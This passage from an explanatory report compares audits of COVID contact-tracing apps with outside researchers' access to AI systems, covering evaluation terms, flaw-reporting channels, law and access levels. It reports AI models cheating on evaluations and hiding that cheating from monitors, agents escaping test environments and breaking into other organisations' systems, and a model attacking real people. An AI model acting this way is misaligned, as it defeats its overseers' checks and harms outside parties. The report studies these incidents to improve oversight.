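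Even the department's technical measure of success is doubtful. In December 2020 it introduced a new Bluetooth method, after which the average upload contained about 4,500 exchanges between phones instead of 2,000. The department took this as a marked improvement. But phones that exchange messages more often record more exchanges even if they meet nobody new. Dividing the department's totals by the number of uploads gives a more mixed picture:

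| Average per upload | 26 April to 15 November 2020 | 16 November 2020 to 15 May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters long and close enough to count | 49 | 39 |
| Different potential close contacts | 3.5 | 5.6 |

These averages can't show whether the new method found more contacts, because the later period has only 44 uploads and begins a month before the new method was introduced, and people's habits had also changed.

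Audits could show that an app was failing, as Richard Nelson did with the bug that stopped locked iPhones from fetching new identifiers. The bug also shows that rushed privacy fixes can introduce new faults. Vanessa Teague told CoinDesk that it came from an encryption change meant to protect users better, and that the government seemed to have released the change without adequate testing. The change was probably the end-to-end encryption in the 5 June 2020 update. The 19 June update fixed the bug.

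An audit of the code could not show whether people would use the app as its designers hoped. The October 2020 code review of Canada's COVID Alert found only minor faults. But Ethos reports that in Ontario only 4 per cent of people with COVID-19 entered their diagnosis in the app during its first two months. Ethos treats this as a failure to report, though most of those people had probably never installed the app. Even by March 2021, only about 16 per cent of the population had downloaded it.

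Privacy protections made some of these questions harder to answer. Norway's first app had sent fewer than ten warnings by the time it closed, according to Heum, but nobody can say how many its replacement sent, because GAEN keeps that information on users' phones. The Ada Lovelace Institute found some signs that the later, GAEN-based app in England and Wales was effective. For most countries, it found too little evidence to judge, partly because governments had not decided in advance how to measure success.

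### Whether promises about the data held

Singapore's TraceTogether team promised that health officials would use the data only for contact tracing, and politicians repeated the promise. In January 2021, after a member of parliament asked about police access, the home affairs ministry acknowledged that the police had obtained TraceTogether data in May 2020 for an investigation.

The police obtained the data without breaking into anything. The TraceTogether team explained that the data had always been subject to the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The data was useless because the suspect had not installed the app. Ethos reports that Singaporeans objected less to the loss of privacy than to the broken assurance and the long delay in admitting it. Some deleted the app or left their tracing tokens (small devices that did the same job)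 at home. The government then passed a law limiting police use of the data to specified serious crimes.

Singapore had published the app's underlying code, and researchers had studied it closely, but the promise was not in the code. A lawyer who compared the promise with the Criminal Procedure Code could have seen that the police had the power to demand the data, but only someone with access to official records could have discovered that they had done so.

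Technical reviewers could assess how much harm would result if officials broke their promises about using the data. For example, a server in the Google/Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) system had no contact records for officials to hand over. Australia kept a central server but made it a crime to use the data for anything other than health purposes. That protection depends on later governments keeping the law and enforcing it.

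A government can also change an app's purpose openly, long after the auditors have finished. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that by 2023 India had turned Aarogya Setu from a contact tracing app into part of a new system for health data and digital identity.

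## How outside researchers reach deployed AI systems in 2026

Anyone who wanted to audit COVIDSafe could download the app and examine its code. The best-known AI products run on their developers' servers, and a user's device receives only the answers. Outside researchers can therefore usually only send requests and study the replies, as Amnesty did with Qatar's server. For deeper access, they need the developer's permission, unless the developer has published the model's weights.

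| Route | Who gets in | What they can test | What they can publish | Who can end the access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use of a product | Anyone with an account | The product's answers | Their results | The developer |
| Developer interface | Almost any paying customer | A model's answers to large numbers of queries | Their results | The developer |
| Researcher programme or bounty | Approved applicants, or anyone who accepts the rules | Whatever the rules cover | Flaws, on the scheme's terms | The developer |
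| Confidential testing | Evaluators the developer agrees to, including government institutes | Unreleased models, raw reasoning, some internal records | What remains after the developer's review | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The inside of the model | Their results | Nobody, once they have a copy |

### Ordinary accounts and developer interfaces

A researcher with an ordinary chatbot account tests the whole product, including the hidden instructions the developer adds to each conversation, the filters that block some questions and answers, and the software that selects which model replies. This suits research on what users experience, but the results can be hard to repeat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer can loosen a filter or send some users to a different model at certain times of day.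 A fault may therefore disappear without anyone having fixed the model.

A developer interface, or API, lets a researcher's program send thousands of questions to a model and collect the answers. This is still black-box access, though some interfaces also return the probability of each word. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites experiments that used such interfaces to uncover more than the developer intended, including training text and characteristics of a model's design. Competitors can use similar methods to copy a model, which helps explain why companies hesitate to give outsiders more access.

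When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access.

### Programmes, bounties and flaw reports

OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free API credit. The credit makes large experiments affordable but does not give researchers deeper access to the model. The terms of bug bounties and other reporting schemes vary widely.

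Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. The channels that belong to three large developers look like this:

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
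| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No |

Much of what worries people about AI does not count as a "vulnerability". Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be reporting a vulnerability in this sense.

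The same trick can often defeat the safeguards of several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Someone who finds such a trick has to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers interviewed by Longpre and colleagues did not know that these reporting channels existed.

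The team built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to deal with this. The person who found the flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. The answers determine the remaining questions, only six of which are compulsory. The system then produces a machine-readable report, which the finder can keep or send through the system to any number of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The system stores no copy by default.

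FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. With it, the COVIDSafe volunteers would not have had to message foreign officials on LinkedIn, but it cannot make companies act on the reports they receive.

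### Testing under a confidentiality agreement

Some evaluators get more access to a model in exchange for giving the developer a say over what they publish. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also answered a questionnaire about risks and told METR about incidents inside the company.

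METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

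METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. It based this partly on test scores OpenAI had shared, so readers had to trust OpenAI's figures as well as METR's judgment.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was only about confidential information, and the review did not change the conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

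Outside researchers faced tighter conditions after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

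Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues note that a few of these arrangements have included access to chains of thought and internal documents. Outsiders may learn little about the terms. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the US government declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

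### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI also published principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

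In the negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One described proposals to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but a third person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

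On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

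Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its access to OpenAI before starting. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, and selected tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individuals and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove other non-public information. The full version of its report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

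Apollo Research's project is larger, with six people and four months. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes its conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the pilots but says they do not keep Altman's promise.

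The most valuable term for readers may be the researchers' right to describe the restrictions on their work, because readers then know roughly where the gaps are, even if they don't know what is in them. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such disclosure "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

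Transluce will set out its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. For example, its check on past employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. More fundamentally, no rule about the current contract can stop an evaluator from worrying about the next one. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who softens a report to be invited back, but offers it as an illustration, not as evidence that any real evaluator has done so. The incentive is real, however, and Brundage and colleagues, who are far friendlier to the evaluators, also write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access.

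### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Goyal and colleagues studied four such models, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and recorded each one's internal activity as it processed a lie. They needed computers powerful enough to run the models, but nobody had to approve their questions or read their paper first. A licence can restrict what people do with the weights, but the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

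The weights are still only part of a deployed product, which also includes the company's filters, its monitoring and the tools it connects to the model. Brundage and colleagues explain that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage inside software that lets it take many actions in a row, while strong controls outside the model can keep a riskier one fairly safe. An auditor who knows a model very well from its weights can therefore still misjudge the service built on it.

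### Structured access and the ASPIRE criteria

Publishing a model's weights also gives them to people who want to misuse it. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access to avoid this. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition of structured access as "controlled, arm's length interactions with AI systems" through cloud-based interfaces. An ordinary developer interface is a simple example. Researchers may need more access than it offers, and Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in 2023 that how much more depends on the kind of research.

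Anderljung and colleagues proposed six requirements for outside scrutiny, abbreviated ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means trying to break a model and looking for faults nobody has thought of, instead of only running standard tests. They cite Volkswagen, which built cars that met emissions limits only during regulators' tests, as an example of how standard tests can fail. Proportionality means examining riskier systems more closely.

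Current arrangements meet the requirement of independence least well. Anderljung and colleagues ask who controls the choice and funding of evaluators, what they may investigate, what they may see, and what happens to the results. They write that "whoever controls how access is granted holds de-facto veto power" over the work. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on access requests and can restrict publication. Refusing payment from OpenAI removes one means of influence but leaves these controls in place.

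Time is one of the resources outside researchers need. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the most capable models to undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny before release. A six-week pilot contributes to that scrutiny and need not fill the six months by itself, but the six days allowed for the Hugging Face investigation look very short by comparison.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to replace one-off agreements with regular audits, and to label each audit with the confidence it can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

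| Level | Length | Main access | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions of a model, with chains of thought and the option to turn off some filters; limited internal information | Limited confidence about one system |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Some of the model's internals, extensive internal documents, interviews with staff | Moderate confidence about systems and company practices |
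| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | High confidence about the company |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Detection of deliberate deception |

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, so, they say, the audits possible now can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor.

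The levels apply to companies because a sound assessment of one model can mislead people about the company that made it. A developer has many models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an auditor may see only the ones that behave best. A company might also protect its public interface well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

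METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1, judged by access alone. Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 in some ways, such as its length, use of training records and discussions with staff. But it covers only one kind of risk, whereas Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine misuse, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The proposal has broad support among specialists, but many of its writers work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to take seriously the proposal's suggestion that a public-interest body should audit the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

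### Asking questions without seeing the system

Another proposal would let outsiders get answers from a private system without seeing the rest of it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that does this. The researcher writes a question as a program and sends it to the system's owner. If the owner approves it, the program runs on the private data, and the researcher receives only the result.

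Researchers used the system to study recommendations on the French video site Dailymotion. They wrote their program with mock data, and the company ran it on real records. The researchers found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

A later trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested a harder case, in which both sides have secrets. The institute would not want to reveal questions about dangerous biology, and Anthropic would not want to reveal its model's weights. OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that issues certificates showing which program it has run. Each side could confirm that only the approved test ran, and the test itself took less than two hours.

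The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with public weights, and a public set of biology questions. It showed that the procedure works, but did not test it at the size of a current commercial model. Beers and Toner expect that running it at that size will need significant engineering. They go too far in saying that owners can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses, because a company can still fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the method on its largest models.

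The technology also does not determine who chooses the questions, and in every trial so far the owner could refuse any of them. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that would make companies accept important research they would prefer to decline.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can see inside a model can attack it more effectively and interpret its behaviour better. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps and whether more queries or computing power could replace it.

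In one study, researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as a simulated auditor and trained it for three tasks. For each task, they varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and how much access it had to the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

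The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

Across 1,650 small models, seeing the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Basic statistics explains most of this. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups, the sampling error in the difference is about

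2σ / √n

Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 makes this error five times smaller. Looking inside the model does not directly reduce the error, because the calculation needs only the model's answers.

Access mattered far more for catching a dishonest developer. In the second task, the developer sometimes replied with the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated reply as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe given only the answers scored 0.50, however many it was given. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average, to only about 0.69.

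The third task was to detect lies by the four language models with downloadable weights. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answered correctly. These are the average scores:

| Replies available for training the probe | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

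Access to one hidden layer with 100 replies gave better results than 3,000 replies without that access. Access to further layers added almost nothing, except on the Mistral model. On that model, extra data could also make up for missing access.

Probes with full access to the model and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind they did no better than chance, and more access sometimes made them worse, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

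The results support the claims of Casper's group about manipulation and, with reservations, about lies, but not about fairness. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but more queries would not help someone check whether the company's answers are genuine.

But each probe was trained to detect a known target using labelled examples, and auditors often have neither. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues that is closer to the auditors' situation. Teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only an interface did not. The new study did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents, and two of its three tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so it leaves much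 of the case for deeper access unaddressed.

### The legal position

Contract law is usually the first legal obstacle for a researcher who tests an AI product without an agreement with the company. Terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the service, which much safety testing involves, and the company can close the account of anyone who does so. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise researchers a safe harbour from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Beers and Toner support the idea. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to people who follow established good practice. That limit would suit professional auditors better than a volunteer who decompiles an app on the night it launches.

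US criminal law is less of a threat to outside researchers than it used to be. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, ruling that people entitled to obtain information do not violate it merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it covers research into security flaws, so someone testing a chatbot for bias or deception has less certain protection.

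US copyright law also forbids breaking the technical locks on software, with an exemption for security research. The government reviews such exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused to add one for research into bias and other faults in generative AI, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

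Neither of these laws requires a company to give outsiders access to its systems. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines the term so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits.

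The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safe harbour for AI evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, though the companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, and not to delay findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. OpenAI signed the code, but METR's account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol still described OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions and mentioned no time limit.

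The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give internal data to researchers whom national regulators have vetted, so that they can study risks to society. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The requirement applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can help a researcher study the AI that ranks posts on a social network, but it does not cover a model that a company offers only through a developer interface. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give the National Science Foundation a similar role in vetting researchers who study social media.

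## Which lessons carry over to AI

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the app audits with the testing of AI systems, so most of the links between them are inferences from separate cases. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, such as finance, transport and health care. Six lessons from the apps have parallels in AI, but models differ from apps in ways that weaken the case for doing everything publicly.

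### Uninvited testers ask different questions

Volunteers reported flaws in COVIDSafe that allowed tracking within hours of its launch, although the government's chosen reviewers had already seen the code. Face recognition has a similar history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested companies' face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for everyone. Raji and colleagues report that this changed only after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by outside researchers. The institute then found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

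Outsiders also noticed what OpenAI had missed when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face was a victim rather than an auditor, but it did not need an invitation to look.

Invited testers still matter. The professionals who tested Switzerland's COVID certificate found far more flaws than the public did. Uninvited testers are most useful for investigating questions that no testing contract covers.

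### What evaluators may publish

The rule against publishing flaws in the first British app without NHSX's consent lasted less than two weeks. AI companies often keep similar control over publication. Raji and colleagues cite the case of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, as evidence that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit the software and controlled publication of the audit.

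Two METR publications on Anthropic show that the wording of such a clause is a poor predictor of its effect. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review of part of the August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

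The difference probably comes from the depth of access. METR based the first review on a single document written by Anthropic, while the second drew on inside information that a competitor would like to have. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, so a report may have no redactions because the reviewers saw little.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, but METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most valuable for such evidence.

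### How a fix can hide a flaw

The testers of Germany's Corona-Warn-App found that an attacker could still alter its error log page after the first repair. A bad repair to an AI model can be worse, because it may make the flaw harder to see without removing it.

Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to explain how. In training, an AI system earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. If the task is impossible, the system can give up and earn 0, or cheat. Cheating has a small cost, k, and hiding the cheating costs a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d<sub>O</sub> and hidden cheating with a lower probability, d<sub>K</sub>. The developer then introduces a fix, which is to withhold the reward whenever the monitor catches the system cheating. The average payoffs become

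open cheating = 1 − d<sub>O</sub> − k

hidden cheating = 1 − d<sub>K</sub> − k − c

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 50 per cent of hidden cheating, and k and c are both 0.05. Before the fix, open cheating yielded 0.95 and hidden cheating 0.90, so training favoured open cheating. After the fix, open cheating yields 0.05 and hidden cheating 0.40, so the system learns to hide its cheating. On impossible tasks it cheats as often as before, but the share of attempts that the monitor catches falls from 90 to 50 per cent, which the developer could easily mistake for progress. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 90 per cent of hidden cheating.

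Real training is far more complicated than this, but Hochberg cites an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its written reasoning.

Hochberg recommends checking a fix with a second monitor that had no part in the training. An outside tester could provide one. Hochberg also wants developers to report incidents, fixes and the results of independent checks to an independent body, because developers hold most of the evidence.

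One audit is not enough, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Closed layers

SwissCovid's public code did not show how the app detected contacts, because that was handled by Google and Apple's exposure notification system (GAEN), which was closed. An AI agent is similarly divided into a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. A company can publish one and keep the other closed.

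According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. Solaiman added that reproducing someone else's test may require the model's weights.

AI has another layer that even the developer cannot easily read. Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

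An evaluator who reads all of a model's written reasoning could therefore still miss much of how it reached an answer. Google's engineers could have checked the source code and told Leith and Farrell exactly how GAEN measured distance, but OpenAI's engineers have no such code to consult for a calculation that Astra did without writing it out.

### One fault in several models

One bug in Singapore's OpenTrace code also affected Australia's app. AI systems can also share a fault through a common supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real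 internet. Correcting that partner's setup would remove the shared cause, as correcting OpenTrace did.

Other faults recur in separately built models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during a test at AISI. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated, and models from other companies gave similar results. These companies share no code to correct, so each would have to change its own model. A researcher who finds such a fault in one model therefore has good reason to report it to every major developer.

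### The incident that a scan missed

The University of Adelaide ranked COVIDSafe among the world's safest apps after a scan that could not have detected its worst flaw. Anthropic's first search for the four incidents also gave too favourable a result. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. But the search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January.

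Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The size of the second scan is less reassuring than it sounds, because a search that overlooks a certain kind of incident will overlook it in any number of files. That it found the known incidents again is better evidence, but still weak. If the scan had an 80 per cent chance of catching each incident independently, it would catch all four with probability

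0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41

A scan that misses 20% of incidents would still pass this check about 40% of the time. Anthropic could learn more by planting simulated incidents in the files and counting how many the scan finds.

A company can also use a narrow test as advertising. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, claimed that its software was 100 per cent accurate across all demographic groups when tested with a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its photographs, which had led to legal action in the United States and Europe.

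### Released weights stay released

The British government could publish the code of its first contact tracing app while keeping the server keys and users' data secret. An AI model's weights are much harder to separate into parts that are safe to publish and parts that aren't. A model that can find software flaws for someone to repair can also find them for an attacker, and a developer can't publish the weights for inspection without releasing that ability too.

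A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses which of its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This limit would have little effect if anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

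Flaws are also harder to fix in AI models whose weights have been released. Australia could send a corrected COVIDSafe to most users through the app stores, but people who have downloaded a flawed model can keep using it. Publishing a flaw in released weights may therefore help attackers as long as copies exist.

This is a strong argument against requiring every developer to release its weights for scrutiny, but a much weaker one against letting anyone test a product through an ordinary account, since that does not give them the weights.

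### Flaws without a line to delete

Joel Reardon thought Google could stop Android from logging contact data by deleting one line of code. Few flaws in an AI model's behaviour can be fixed that way. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's test in simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Since the model could already give the right answer, teaching it that answer would not obviously fix the problem.

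Training can also improve a model's behaviour in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. Hochberg describes an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more generally, pursuing goals their developers had not intended. Standard safety training made these models behave well in chat-like tests, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

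Developers can fix some problems cleanly, such as by closing the loophole that made cheating possible or cutting off a test computer's internet connection. But for a flaw in the model itself, a disclosure deadline may pass before anyone knows how to fix it. Mussared and Tiu kept their details private for 45 days, which gave Australia enough time to fix COVIDSafe. If a researcher gives a company the same time to retrain a model, there may still be no fix.

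### Findings too dangerous to publish

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Claude (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that GAEN used to make its rotating identifiers. Neither attack affected any system in use.

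Publication let other people check the results, though some are easier to check than others. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

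The next discovery was too dangerous to handle this way. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

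*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a partial confirmation from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms now in use but posed no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency had briefed the centre. Everyone else has to rely on what the two companies and two governments say.

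Secrecy is justified here because an update cannot repair a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many others will surely take longer. Publishing the methods now would give attackers at least several months to use them.

But secrecy also prevents some harmless checks. The two companies write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and outsiders cannot verify this without the dates. People could question Google's similar claim about its fix for Android's log because AppCensus had kept a dated record. Secrecy may not last long either, since the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

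The weaknesses are in cryptography, not in the models that found them. But an auditor who found a reliable way to make a public model produce such an attack would face the same choice. No contact tracing audit uncovered anything comparable. The ministry could quickly repair even the flaw in Qatar's server.

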